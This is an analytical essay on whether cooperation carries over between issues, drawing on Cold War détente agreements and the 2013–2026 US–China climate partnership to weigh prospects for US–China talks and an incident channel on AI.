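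American and Soviet ships and aircraft often followed each other closely and sometimes staged mock attacks, so a collision could have started a fight. In mid-May, Soviet negotiators still wanted fixed minimum distances, whereas the Americans wanted only a general duty of prudence. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the agreement adopted the American position, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question. It banned simulated attacks and shining spotlights on the other side's bridge. It also required advance notice of dangerous activities, reports through naval attachés and a yearly review, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

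Strategic weapons were much harder to negotiate. Pulcini, in *The 1972 Moscow Summit*, describes two and a half years of talks that remained close to failure until the end. They succeeded partly because the negotiators left so much out of the interim agreement, including bombers and the number of warheads on each missile.

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger advised Nixon that he would probably not want to spend much time with the Soviet leaders on the side agreements, except for commercial matters. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that these agreements "were not politically significant", and that the approaching summit had helped push both bureaucracies to finish them. He recalled that the biggest problem was that the White House and the departments competed for the credit. They compromised by having cabinet members sign most of the agreements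 at the summit while Nixon and Brezhnev watched.

A summit can evidently cover many subjects without one crowding out the others, provided officials settle the details beforehand. The Moscow meeting is also some evidence for carry-over, because the arms talks gave the leaders a reason to meet, and the meeting set a deadline for officials working on health and space. But a deadline mostly speeds up agreements that both sides already want. Nixon also had other reasons for a summit, including his hope that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace.

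### What Nixon and Kissinger meant by linkage

Nixon explained his approach to linkage in a February 1969 letter to his secretaries of state and defence (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He believed that real cooperation in one place could not last long alongside confrontation in another, and he feared that Moscow would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while it caused trouble elsewhere. He therefore wanted to time the arms talks according to progress in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam, though he did not want "artificial linkages" between particular details.

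Nixon, the president most associated with linkage, made one exception to it. The previous administration had tried to keep disputes elsewhere from affecting areas of common interest, and he accepted that this might be sensible for cultural or scientific exchanges. This kind of cooperation later covered health and the environment.

Two days after the letter, Kissinger told reporters that he could think of many recent dangers of war caused by political conflict, but hardly any caused by the balance of weapons. Some journalists concluded that Nixon would not discuss arms until Moscow helped with other problems. Nixon denied this to congressional leaders, saying that he wanted progress on both but that neither was "a condition" of the other.

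He predicted that cooperation could not survive in a bad relationship, much as Wang Yi has warned about climate talks. His policy also included a threat that Washington would delay arms talks if Moscow misbehaved. If the talks then stopped, an observer could easily mistake the effect of the threat for proof of the prediction.

Events in the spring of 1972 did not fit the prediction well. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that North Vietnam, armed by the Soviet Union, launched a huge offensive against the South, and that the United States responded by bombing the North and mining its harbours weeks before the summit. Brezhnev still received Nixon, because both governments wanted the agreements enough to set aside a war in which they supported opposite sides.

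### Cooperation that came before détente

Soviet and American doctors worked together long before their governments agreed to limit missiles. In 1956, the Soviet virologists Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoly Smorodintsev visited the United States, and the American researcher Albert Sabin later sent them his experimental polio vaccine. Many American children had already received a different vaccine, so Sabin needed to test his elsewhere. Soviet doctors gave it to more than 10 million people in 1959, and the results helped persuade American regulators to license it.

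In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox. Progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began a larger programme under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed staff and money. The programme continued through the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the Vietnam War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

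Scientists in other fields also began meeting early. The Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons started in 1957. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) traces official scientific exchanges to an agreement of January 1958. The agreement provided for visits between the two countries' academies of sciences, which the Soviet side had suggested, and the academies agreed on a programme in 1959.

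The arms agreements of 1972 therefore can't have started cooperation on health. There is also little sign that health cooperation led to the arms agreements. Virologists played no obvious part in the exchanges on missile defence that Adler traced, and any general trust built by the polio work didn't prevent the Berlin crisis of 1961 or the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

### Whether the side agreements helped arms control

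By 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had 11 agreements on science and technology, covering subjects from housing to artificial hearts. If cooperation spreads when officials reuse channels, some of these agreements should have become useful for arms control, but the negotiators mostly did not need them. Kissinger dealt privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, formal delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna, and a special commission handled complaints about the ABM Treaty.

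The clearest example of reusing scientific ties came after détente had ended. The US and Soviet academies of sciences, worried about nuclear war, sent security specialists to an exploratory meeting in June 1981. They began regular closed discussions on arms control in January 1982 and had held 30 by 2004, according to the National Research Council. The American academy had suspended joint workshops in 1980 because the Soviet government had exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it exempted the arms control talks. This is good evidence that an old scientific relationship can serve a new purpose. But the academies had been building that relationship since 1959, so the 1972 summit deserves little credit for it.

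Earthquake research had similar potential because seismic instruments can also detect nuclear tests. Under the environmental agreement, the United States had installed a seismograph on the Soviet island of Sakhalin. American officials demanded it back in 1980 because Soviet officials had consistently failed to provide its data, according to State Department documents in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*. In 1986, the Soviet academy let scientists working with an American environmental group place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and wanted a test ban, which probably mattered more than any earlier project.

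The agreement on incidents at sea led directly to more cooperation, though only on a closely related problem. At their first annual review, in 1973, the two navies agreed to protect merchant ships as well. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) partly credits the admirals' good personal relationship. It also reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade.

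### From Helsinki to the air pollution convention

The best evidence that détente helped with another global problem is the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Scandinavian scientists had found that sulphur from other countries' power stations was making Scandinavian lakes acidic. No country could solve this alone, and winds carried pollution across the border between the two Cold War alliances.

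Cold War politics at first hindered environmental cooperation. Less than two weeks after signing the environmental agreement in Moscow, the Soviet Union boycotted the UN's first big environmental conference, in Stockholm, because East Germany could not take part on equal terms with West Germany. Soviet leaders used environmental diplomacy to put pressure on their rivals over Germany, even as they began to cooperate with Washington on pollution.

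Détente removed that obstacle. The two German states recognised each other's existence in a treaty of December 1972 and joined the UN the next year. At the Moscow summit, Nixon and Brezhnev had also agreed that preparations for a European security conference could go ahead once the Berlin agreement was complete. Thirty-five states signed the conference's Final Act in Helsinki in August 1975. Along with its better-known passages on borders and human rights, the Act called for joint monitoring of air pollution that crossed frontiers.

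Brezhnev then proposed European conferences on energy, transport and the environment. Western governments were wary, but Norway and Sweden saw an opportunity to deal with acid rain. More than 30 governments signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979, about six weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

The convention outlived détente. It took effect in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and in 1985 the Soviet Union joined a protocol to cut sulphur pollution by 30%. The United States and Britain did not join. Joining was easier for the Soviet Union than for most countries, because prevailing winds brought it more pollution than they carried away and because the protocol let countries cut either their total emissions or the pollution that crossed their borders.

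This is a strong case of political détente leading to environmental cooperation, because each step connects to the next and the dispute between the two German states had clearly been a barrier. It is a weaker precedent for AI talks, because the improvement that mattered was a general settlement in Europe. Without that settlement, it is doubtful that a ceiling on missiles would have brought the Soviet Union into the negotiations. The closest equivalent today would be a settlement between the United States and China over Taiwan, which is a much larger step than an AI incident channel.

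### Biological weapons and the trade agreement

In their Moscow communiqué, Nixon and Brezhnev called the new Biological Weapons Convention "an essential disarmament measure". Their governments and Britain's were the treaty's depositaries, responsible for looking after it and recording who joined. The following year, Soviet leaders began setting up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a vast biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, said the programme included work on smallpox, which Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate.

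Cooperation on health and missiles neither made the Soviet government honest about biological weapons nor exposed its deception. In the early 1980s, a Soviet virologist spent six months at a cancer institute in Boston, doing research that included comparing mouse leukaemia viruses. Exchanges like this took place in open laboratories, so American scientists could learn a great deal about Soviet biology without learning anything about the closed laboratories.

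The nuclear arms agreements were easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites could not show what a laboratory was growing, and the convention had no inspectors. Kydd would expect a hostile government to sign such a convention, since it could appear cooperative while giving up little, as long as its weapons programme stayed secret.

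Trade was another disappointment. Nixon and Kissinger had hoped to use it to reward Soviet restraint, and the two governments signed a trade agreement in October 1972. But Senator Henry Jackson and Congressman Charles Vanik wanted Moscow to let more people, especially Jews, emigrate. Their amendment, which became law in January 1975, denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement within days. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

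Jackson and Vanik had tied trade to a demand on emigration that Soviet leaders were unwilling to meet in public, and both trade and emigration suffered. But at first the dispute did not stop cooperation in other areas. American and Soviet crews still met in orbit in July 1975, and the Helsinki conference ended successfully two weeks later.

### Which agreements kept working in 1980–85

The invasion of Afghanistan did much more damage. Jimmy Carter withdrew the SALT II strategic arms treaty from Senate consideration, stopped grain sales and boycotted the Moscow Olympics, as the Office of the Historian's *U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1981–1991* recounts. He also cut scientific exchanges to punish the Soviet Union, a hostage effect. In the first half of 1980, activity under the 11 agreements fell to 25% of its level a year earlier.

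By 1983 it had fallen to about 20%, but documents from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library show large differences. The middle column gives American participation in 1982 as a share of its 1979 level.

| Agreement | 1982 level | Position by early 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | Renewed; joint physics experiments under way |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% | In force, with few new projects expected |
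| Transportation | 50% | Suspended in 1983 |
| Environment | 45% | In force, without an American co-chairman |
| Agriculture | 21% | Little more than an exchange of data |
| Science and technology | 11% | Lapsed in 1982 |
| World oceans | 5% | In force, with a few visitors |
| Energy | 0% | Lapsed in 1982 |

The documents give no 1982 figure for the housing and space agreements. Washington renewed the housing agreement and let the space agreement lapse. The space, energy, and science and technology agreements all ended as punishment for martial law in Poland, and the transportation agreement ended because a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983.

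Cooperation on health did comparatively well because American officials regarded it as humanitarian. In other fields, they tended to spare projects that gave the United States something it could not easily get alone. Transportation activity almost stopped in early 1980 but then recovered because American aviation officials wanted Soviet-bloc support for making their designs international standards. Counting exchanges can understate such benefits. The oceans agreement had almost no activity in 1982, but shortly before, 13 American scientists had sailed to the Antarctic on a Soviet ship, using ship time worth about $1.25 million.

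American officials also kept the agreements in force so that they could expand cooperation again if relations improved. This only partly worked. A ban on high-level contacts prevented anyone from approving new projects, and by early 1984 State Department officials admitted that they had kept the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". The Soviet side made matters worse in agriculture by refusing any exchange unless senior officials met first.

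Some of the decline was financial rather than political. Visits between the academies fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, and the National Research Council attributes this to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation. From the dates alone, an observer would probably have attributed the drop to the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

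The agreement on incidents at sea was the most durable. In 1980, the American delegation attended the annual review but turned down lavish social events outside Moscow. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) reports that the Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued under Ronald Reagan. Ships still collided occasionally, most famously in the Black Sea in 1988, but the two navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

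The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted because both navies needed it more when relations were bad, and because officers could run it without asking their leaders for new decisions. It also wasn't much of a reward to Moscow, so suspending it would have been a poor punishment. Suspension would have endangered American sailors too.

When relations improved, the other programmes recovered together. The American academy restored broad cooperation in 1985, during what the National Research Council calls a general warming between the governments. After Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November, their officials negotiated 13 new exchange agreements (*U.S, Soviets OK Cultural Exchanges*, Los Angeles Times, August 1986). The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* describes the revival of the space agreement.

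Sceptics who doubt that cooperation on one issue carries over to others would expect this joint fall and recovery. The wide differences between agreements are harder for them to explain, but humanitarian value and American self-interest account for most of those differences. There is little sign that any agreement survived because cooperation on another issue had built trust.

### Rival readings of détente

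Pulcini asks whether the 1972 summit was a lost opportunity or the start of something larger. The arms agreements support the second reading, since they set the first limits on strategic missiles and began a system of verification that later treaties could build on. But she observes that the American idea of an "indivisibility of détente" tied arms control to the overall US–Soviet relationship, so arms control lost momentum when that relationship worsened.

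American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* is harsher about the Basic Principles, arguing that the declaration hid the two countries' real conflicts and was bound to disappoint. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the period, thought the two sides had never agreed on what détente meant. Washington expected Soviet restraint in the developing world, while Moscow expected recognition as an equal and saw no reason to stop supporting revolutions.

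Jeremi Suri argued instead in *Power and Protest* (2003) that leaders in Washington, Moscow and other capitals wanted stability abroad because protest movements were threatening their authority at home. If he is right, unrest was a shared cause of cooperation on several issues.

Assessments of the scientific programmes are also mixed. In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey reviewed an evaluation of the science and technology agreement and found that the agreement's record could be read as a partial success or a partial failure. The National Research Council claims more confidently that scientific contacts "undoubtedly contributed" to the Soviet Union's eventual collapse by letting its scientists see a more open system. If so, Chinese leaders, who have studied the Soviet collapse closely, may worry that scientific contact with Americans could have the same effect in China.

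### From missiles to AI

AI diplomacy resembles détente in that two governments again matter much more than the others. But when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, their governments owned the weapons it limited, and no company could build a rival system on its own. Private companies develop most of the leading AI models, so a president needs to be able to make them keep a promise about AI before making it.

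AI is also harder to count than missiles. Negotiators could base the SALT agreement on the number of land-based launchers, roughly 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet, because satellites could see them. Inspectors might count data centres or advanced chips, but the same chips can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, and someone can copy a finished model in secret. In this respect AI is closer to biology than to missiles, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is the more worrying precedent.

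The 1972 limits left room for evasion even though they were countable. The interim agreement did not restrict warheads, so both countries put several on each missile. An AI agreement that limited chips might likewise encourage companies to get more from each chip, and it would probably go out of date sooner. The first SALT negotiations lasted from November 1969 to May 1972. The same length of time passed between the Bletchley summit and the decision by Trump and Xi to resume AI talks, and AI systems changed far more in that time than missiles did during SALT.

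The naval agreement is the closest match for an AI incident channel. It dealt with accidents, required no cuts in forces and was most useful in a crisis. If the comparison holds, a channel that technical officials run and use for routine business might survive a quarrel over Taiwan. But cooperation would probably spread only to closely related dangers, as the naval rules were extended to merchant ships. AI accidents would also be harder to verify. When two ships came too close, both crews saw it, so each navy could check the other's account. An AI accident may take place entirely inside one company's computers, and the other government might learn of it only if its rival chose to report it.

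## The US–China climate partnership of 2014–2016

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to AI diplomacy, have already tried to build a wider relationship around one global risk, climate change. Between 2013 and 2016, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a series of climate agreements that helped produce the Paris Agreement. Some American officials hoped this work would also steady a relationship troubled by disputes over hacking, trade and the South China Sea.

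### How the two governments built it

American and Chinese experts had held unofficial climate talks for more than a year by March 2009, when China's chief climate negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, visited Washington, according to Carnegie Endowment (2009). On that visit Xie met Todd Stern, Obama's climate envoy. Stern recalled in a Georgetown University podcast interview, *Todd Stern* (2019), that he told Xie climate could become a "positive pillar" of the relationship, so he evidently hoped from the start that working together on climate would help the rest of the relationship.

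The first big test, the UN climate conference in Copenhagen that December, went badly. Obama walked uninvited into a meeting between China's premier, Wen Jiabao, and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Within an hour, China, which had always resisted international review of developing countries' emissions reports, accepted some. But the full conference refused to adopt the deal and only took note of it.

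The partnership took shape in 2013, after John Kerry became secretary of state. Its main steps were these.

| Date and place | Step | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013, Beijing | Climate Change Working Group | Joint projects on vehicles, power grids and other sources of emissions; Stern and Xie as chairs |
| June 2013, Sunnylands, California | Agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Use of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to reduce these heat-trapping gases |
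| November 2014, Beijing | Joint announcement | Each country's emissions target for the Paris conference |
| September 2015, Washington | Joint presidential statement | Shared positions for Paris; a Chinese carbon market and climate fund |
| March 2016, Washington | Joint presidential statement | A promise to sign the Paris Agreement in April and join it that year |
| September 2016, Hangzhou | Formal entry into the Paris Agreement | Both countries joined on the same day |

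The working group had a regular deadline because it reported every summer to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a meeting of senior officials. Stern considered the HFC agreement the biggest result of the Sunnylands summit, the first meeting between Obama and Xi as presidents. China had previously argued that the ozone treaty was the wrong place to deal with HFCs, gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators.

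The announcement of November 2014 took about nine months of secret negotiation. In January, Kerry asked Stern for a new project, and one of Stern's colleagues suggested that the presidents announce their Paris targets together when Xi hosted a Pacific summit that autumn. Stern doubted that China would agree, because it usually negotiated alongside other developing countries. In February, the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014) publicly committed the two governments only to sharing information about their plans for after 2020.

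The journalist Jeff Goodell reconstructed the rest in *How a deal was sealed*, from interviews with Stern and John Podesta, Obama's White House adviser on climate. According to Goodell, Chinese leaders were interested at first but not eager. Obama wrote to Xi in March about climate, North Korea and the South China Sea. In July, Chinese officials said a deal might have to wait until 2015. Obama sent a second letter in September, mainly about what the presidents could announce in November. Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli then told him in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead.

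In late October, Chinese negotiators finally offered 2030 as the year by which China's emissions would stop rising. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, had already approved 2030. So the Americans asked China to also publish an internal goal for non-fossil energy. Chinese negotiators agreed the day before the summit began.

Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and that about 20% of its energy would then come from non-fossil sources. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* estimated that China would need 800–1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission power, nearly as much as the American electricity system could generate.

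Much of this might have happened without the partnership. The 20% figure was already a Chinese goal, and the White House expected China's emissions to peak early because of economic reform and efforts to clean the air. China came close to 20% in 2024, six years before the deadline. The negotiations probably affected when and how publicly China made its promises more than how much it would cut.

### From Beijing to Paris and Kigali

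Governments had quarrelled for two decades over the division in the 1992 climate convention between developed countries, which were expected to cut emissions, and developing countries, which were not. Once China, the largest developing country, had announced a target alongside the United States, the largest developed one, other countries found it harder to refuse to set their own before the Paris conference in December 2015. Jairam Ramesh, a longtime Indian climate negotiator, told Goodell that Obama and Xi had broken "the logjam of climate politics".

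The European Union had agreed on its own 2030 target in October 2014, three weeks before the Beijing announcement, so some agreement in Paris was already plausible. But the wording of the Paris Agreement shows a more specific American and Chinese influence. In Beijing, the two presidents had accepted the climate convention's principle that countries have different responsibilities and added "in light of different national circumstances", which let a country's duties change as it grew richer. The Paris Agreement contains almost the same phrase.

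The two countries' decision to join the Paris Agreement together at Hangzhou had an even clearer effect. The agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of global emissions had joined. The United States and China produced about 38%. Once they joined, meeting the emissions threshold required countries producing a little over a quarter of the remaining emissions, instead of the nearly nine tenths needed without them. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won his first presidential election.

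The same partnership helped bring about an international agreement on HFCs. At Hangzhou, Obama and Xi promised to seek an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that year (The White House, *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes*, 2016). Six weeks later, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, adopted one. Small island states and the North American countries had proposed such amendments since 2009, and China's change of position at Sunnylands removed a major obstacle. India and the Gulf states still objected, so negotiators gave them until 2028 to freeze their use of HFCs, four years longer than China.

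This is strong evidence that cooperation between two rivals in a private channel can lead to large treaties. But Paris and Kigali both concern climate change and involved the same officials, so they don't show that climate cooperation helped with other risks.

### Whether it helped with anything else

Obama and Xi cooperated on many other subjects in these years. For each subject, the table shows whether that cooperation began before or after the climate cooperation, and how much climate diplomacy probably contributed to it.

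| Subject | Order of events | Likely contribution of climate diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking | Agreement ten months after the joint announcement | Small; the threat of sanctions explains more |
| Ebola | Response began during the secret climate talks | None visible |
| Iran's nuclear programme | Talks since 2006; final deal in July 2015 | None visible |
| Nuclear security summits | Began in 2010, before the working group | None; one of them helped climate diplomacy |
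| Military safety rules | Announced on the same visit as the climate targets | A shared deadline at most |
| South China Sea | Dispute worsened throughout | None |
| Investment treaty | Talks since 2008; never finished | None, or too little to matter |

The agreement on hacking looks like the best candidate for carry-over. Xi and Obama announced it in September 2015, on the same visit as their second climate statement. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets by computer, or knowingly support such theft, to benefit its own companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

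Yet Kerry's first trip to Beijing in 2013 had produced working groups on both hacking and climate, and Eurasia Review's *Xi Jinping's 2015 State Visit To US* notes that the presidents discussed both at Sunnylands. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China suspended the cyber group in response, while the secret climate talks continued. A year of closer contact on climate had not kept a useful channel on hacking open.

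Pressure explains the later agreement better. A week before Xi arrived in 2015, Obama called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", and American officials had told newspapers that they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the matter before the visit. Climate cooperation may have given both presidents more reason to want the visit to succeed, but Xi would have wanted to avoid sanctions during a state visit anyway. The security company FireEye later found that Chinese intrusions had begun to fall in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement.

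The two governments also cooperated on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. American and Chinese health workers served in Liberia at the same time, and China contributed about $130 million to the international response, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Obama Before Bilateral Meeting with President Xi of China*, which includes a summary of the November 2014 visit. Health officials from the two countries had worked together since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and they recognized the danger of Ebola independently of the climate negotiations.

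China joined the United States, Russia and three European powers in talks that led to limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The six had been negotiating with Iran for years and had an interim deal by November 2013, before the secret climate talks began. Russia had no comparable climate partnership with Washington, but shared fears about Iran were evidently enough for it to help finish the work even after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

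The nuclear security summits, at which leaders discussed keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, began in Washington in 2010. China took part from the beginning and later opened a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing with American help. Xi's attendance at the last summit, in March 2016, gave him and Obama an occasion for their third joint climate statement. In this case, a meeting on nuclear security helped climate diplomacy rather than the reverse.

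During the 2014 visit, the two militaries also agreed to notify each other of major activities and to follow rules for encounters at sea. The White House wanted to add advance notice of ballistic missile launches, which would have reduced the danger of mistaking a test for an attack. The two sides had not finished negotiating this when Obama left office, even though climate cooperation was at its height. Such an agreement would have been an obvious sign that trust earned on climate had extended to nuclear weapons.

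Success on climate did not help China and the United States settle their harder disputes. China built artificial islands in the South China Sea in 2014 and 2015 and later armed them, though Xi had said beside Obama in Washington that he did not intend to militarise them. The two governments also failed to complete an investment treaty, which they had called "a top economic priority" in China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Companies in both countries stood to gain from the treaty, but China wanted to keep more industries closed to foreign investors than the United States would accept.

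There is little sign of crowding out either. The November 2014 visit produced agreements on visas, military safety, wildlife smuggling and the spread of weapons, as well as the climate targets. Obama's second letter to Xi narrowed the agenda to what was achievable that autumn, which may have drawn some attention away from North Korea, but officials already had separate channels for that subject.

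### A common cause, or a pillar?

A wish for better relations may have led to both the climate agreements and the other cooperation. Rolling Stone's *The Secret Deal to Save the Planet*, the original version of Goodell's article, reports that American diplomats sensed early in 2014 that China was looking for common ground to improve relations. Climate suited that purpose because coal smoke was making Chinese cities unhealthy and the government already wanted to reduce it.

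But relations were not especially good. Orville Schell, a writer on China, told Goodell that they had been on a "downhill slide" and that there was no warmth between the presidents. An American destroyer sailed close to one of China's artificial islands in October 2015, six weeks before the Paris conference reached agreement. Four days after it did, Obama announced $1.83 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. China protested and threatened sanctions against the companies involved, yet it continued to work with Washington on climate and joined the Paris Agreement alongside the United States in September 2016.

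This is a problem for the view that general relations determine cooperation on each issue. It is also the best argument for Stern's view of climate as a pillar of the relationship. A partnership could be valuable for making an existing rivalry less bitter, even if it led to no agreement on another subject, and nobody knows how Xi would have reacted to the destroyer or the arms sale without it. Stern recalled that Xi described climate as a positive part of the relationship when he met Obama in Paris. The USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) records that the two presidents had already called it "a new pillar".

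Still, it is almost impossible to check whether the partnership prevented disputes that would otherwise have occurred. Stern describes friendlier relations but no other agreement that grew out of the climate talks, though he had good reason to mention one. He also acknowledged that disputes over security, human rights and intellectual property persisted throughout his time in office.

### What happened after Obama

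The political scientist David Victor asked Goodell in 2014 whether the joint announcement was an American climate agreement or only an Obama one. Trump treated it as only Obama's when he announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. High-level climate talks with China lapsed. A few days after Trump's announcement, Xi met California's governor, Jerry Brown, who kept working with Chinese officials on clean energy.

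Joe Biden made Kerry his climate envoy in 2021, and China brought Xie back as Kerry's counterpart. Relations were poor, and senior diplomats had traded insults in front of reporters in Alaska in March. But a month later in Shanghai, Kerry and Xie promised to cooperate "with the seriousness and urgency" that the climate crisis demanded (US State Department, *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing The Climate Crisis*, 2021).

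Kerry wanted to keep climate separate from other disputes, a condition that Beijing rejected early on, according to Asia Society. His adviser Jonathan Pershing told Congress in July 2021 that the United States could separate climate from human rights. CNN (2021) noted that the talks had so far avoided discussing reports of forced labour in China's solar-panel industry. The negotiators' silence did not stop Congress from restricting imports from Xinjiang, the region concerned, later that year.

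In September 2021, Wang Yi replied directly to this approach, warning that a climate "oasis" could not survive in a desert. His prediction was wrong at first. Ten weeks later, at the UN conference in Glasgow, Kerry and Xie issued another joint declaration that included a promise to work together on methane.

The prediction came true on 5 August 2022, when China announced eight measures in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the first by a Speaker of the House in 25 years. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, illegal migration, crime and legal assistance. Kerry objected that suspending the climate talks would punish the whole world, especially poorer countries. But the talks' importance may have been a reason to suspend them, since the Biden administration cared about them and stopping them would do China little immediate harm.

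The suspension lasted about three months, until Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume the talks. A dispute over a Chinese balloon soon slowed diplomacy again. Kerry met Xie in Beijing in July 2023 and at Sunnylands in November (USC US-China Institute, 2023). In their Sunnylands statement, the two countries supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and set up a new working group on climate. The day after the statement was published, Biden and Xi restored military contacts and agreed to cooperate on drugs and hold talks on AI. The climate statement probably didn't cause these agreements, because officials had prepared it as part of the same improvement in relations.

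### Climate contact in 2025 and 2026

Kerry and Xie left their posts around the start of 2024. Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, a Chinese diplomat, took over and continued the talks until Biden's term ended. In November 2024, a week after Trump's re-election, the two governments still held a joint meeting on methane at that year's UN climate conference.

Trump then withdrew again, this time from both the Paris Agreement and the 1992 convention. The State Department closed the office that had run its climate negotiations. Li Gao, China's chief delegate at the UN conference in November 2025, said he hoped the Americans would return one day, according to the Slovak news report *Zelená transformácia je nezvratná a Čína verí, že sa USA niekedy vrátia*, from SITA. Meanwhile, China has found other partners. Liu met Indian officials in April 2026, according to The Tribune's *India, China discuss global climate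 agenda; reaffirm engagement under UNFCCC*. In June, China hosted a ministerial meeting with Canada and the European Union.

Better relations between the US and China have not revived their climate partnership. Before the September 2026 summit, officials planned to discuss trade, AI and the war in Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China officials meet in New York before Trump-Xi Summit*. When Xi and Trump met in November, the subjects China announced included drug smuggling, online fraud, illegal migration and human control of AI, but not climate (RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026)). They and Vladimir Putin promised to produce more oil products, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *China, US and Russia agree to boost oil product output, supplies*.

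Negotiators from nearly 200 countries were then in Antalya, Turkey, for the UN climate conference COP31. The United States sent no official delegation. The conference ended without its main political agreement, which the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected as too weak on fossil fuels and finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean group, told reporters that no single party had "sufficient gravitas" to bring the others together (The Korea Times, *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?*, 2026).

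China's role at COP31 in Antalya is disputed. The Korea Times described China as keeping a low profile. ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China* (2026) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, praised its active and constructive participation, though he needed Chinese help and had a reason to be polite. Whichever account is right, the 2026 conference lacked the kind of understanding between Washington and Beijing that had helped earlier conferences get past their worst disputes.

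### Friendships, treaties and elections

The history since 2013 makes it possible to compare the state of relations with what the American government wanted.

| Period | Wider relations | Did Washington want climate agreements? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | Mixed, with growing disputes | Yes | Close cooperation |
| 2017–20 | Worsening | No | High-level talks lapsed |
| January 2021–July 2022 | Poor | Yes | Two joint statements |
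| August–November 2022 | Crisis over Taiwan | Yes | Beijing suspended talks |
| 2023–24 | Slowly improving | Yes | Talks resumed; new working group |
| 2025–26 | Tariff conflict, then a truce | No | No new joint statements |

Good relations were neither necessary for cooperation nor enough to produce it. The two countries cooperated in 2021, when relations were bad, and did not in 2026, when relations were better. Cooperation required both governments to want something on climate, and even then a serious enough quarrel could interrupt the work. This supports sceptics about carry-over, but it means they should consider what each government wants on a particular issue as well as relations in general.

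Friendship between negotiators helped within those limits. Stern and Xie visited each other's home towns, and Stern took Xie to a baseball game. In an email published by Climate Home News, Xie told Stern that he would always keep "my friend across the Pacific" in his heart. The friendship was useful because it helped them exchange information. Stern said that they kept asking questions until each understood what the other's government really could not accept, which is difficult for negotiators who suspect that every refusal is a bluff. But Beijing suspended the talks between Xie and Kerry in August 2022, even though they also knew each other well. When both men left, their successors continued the work.

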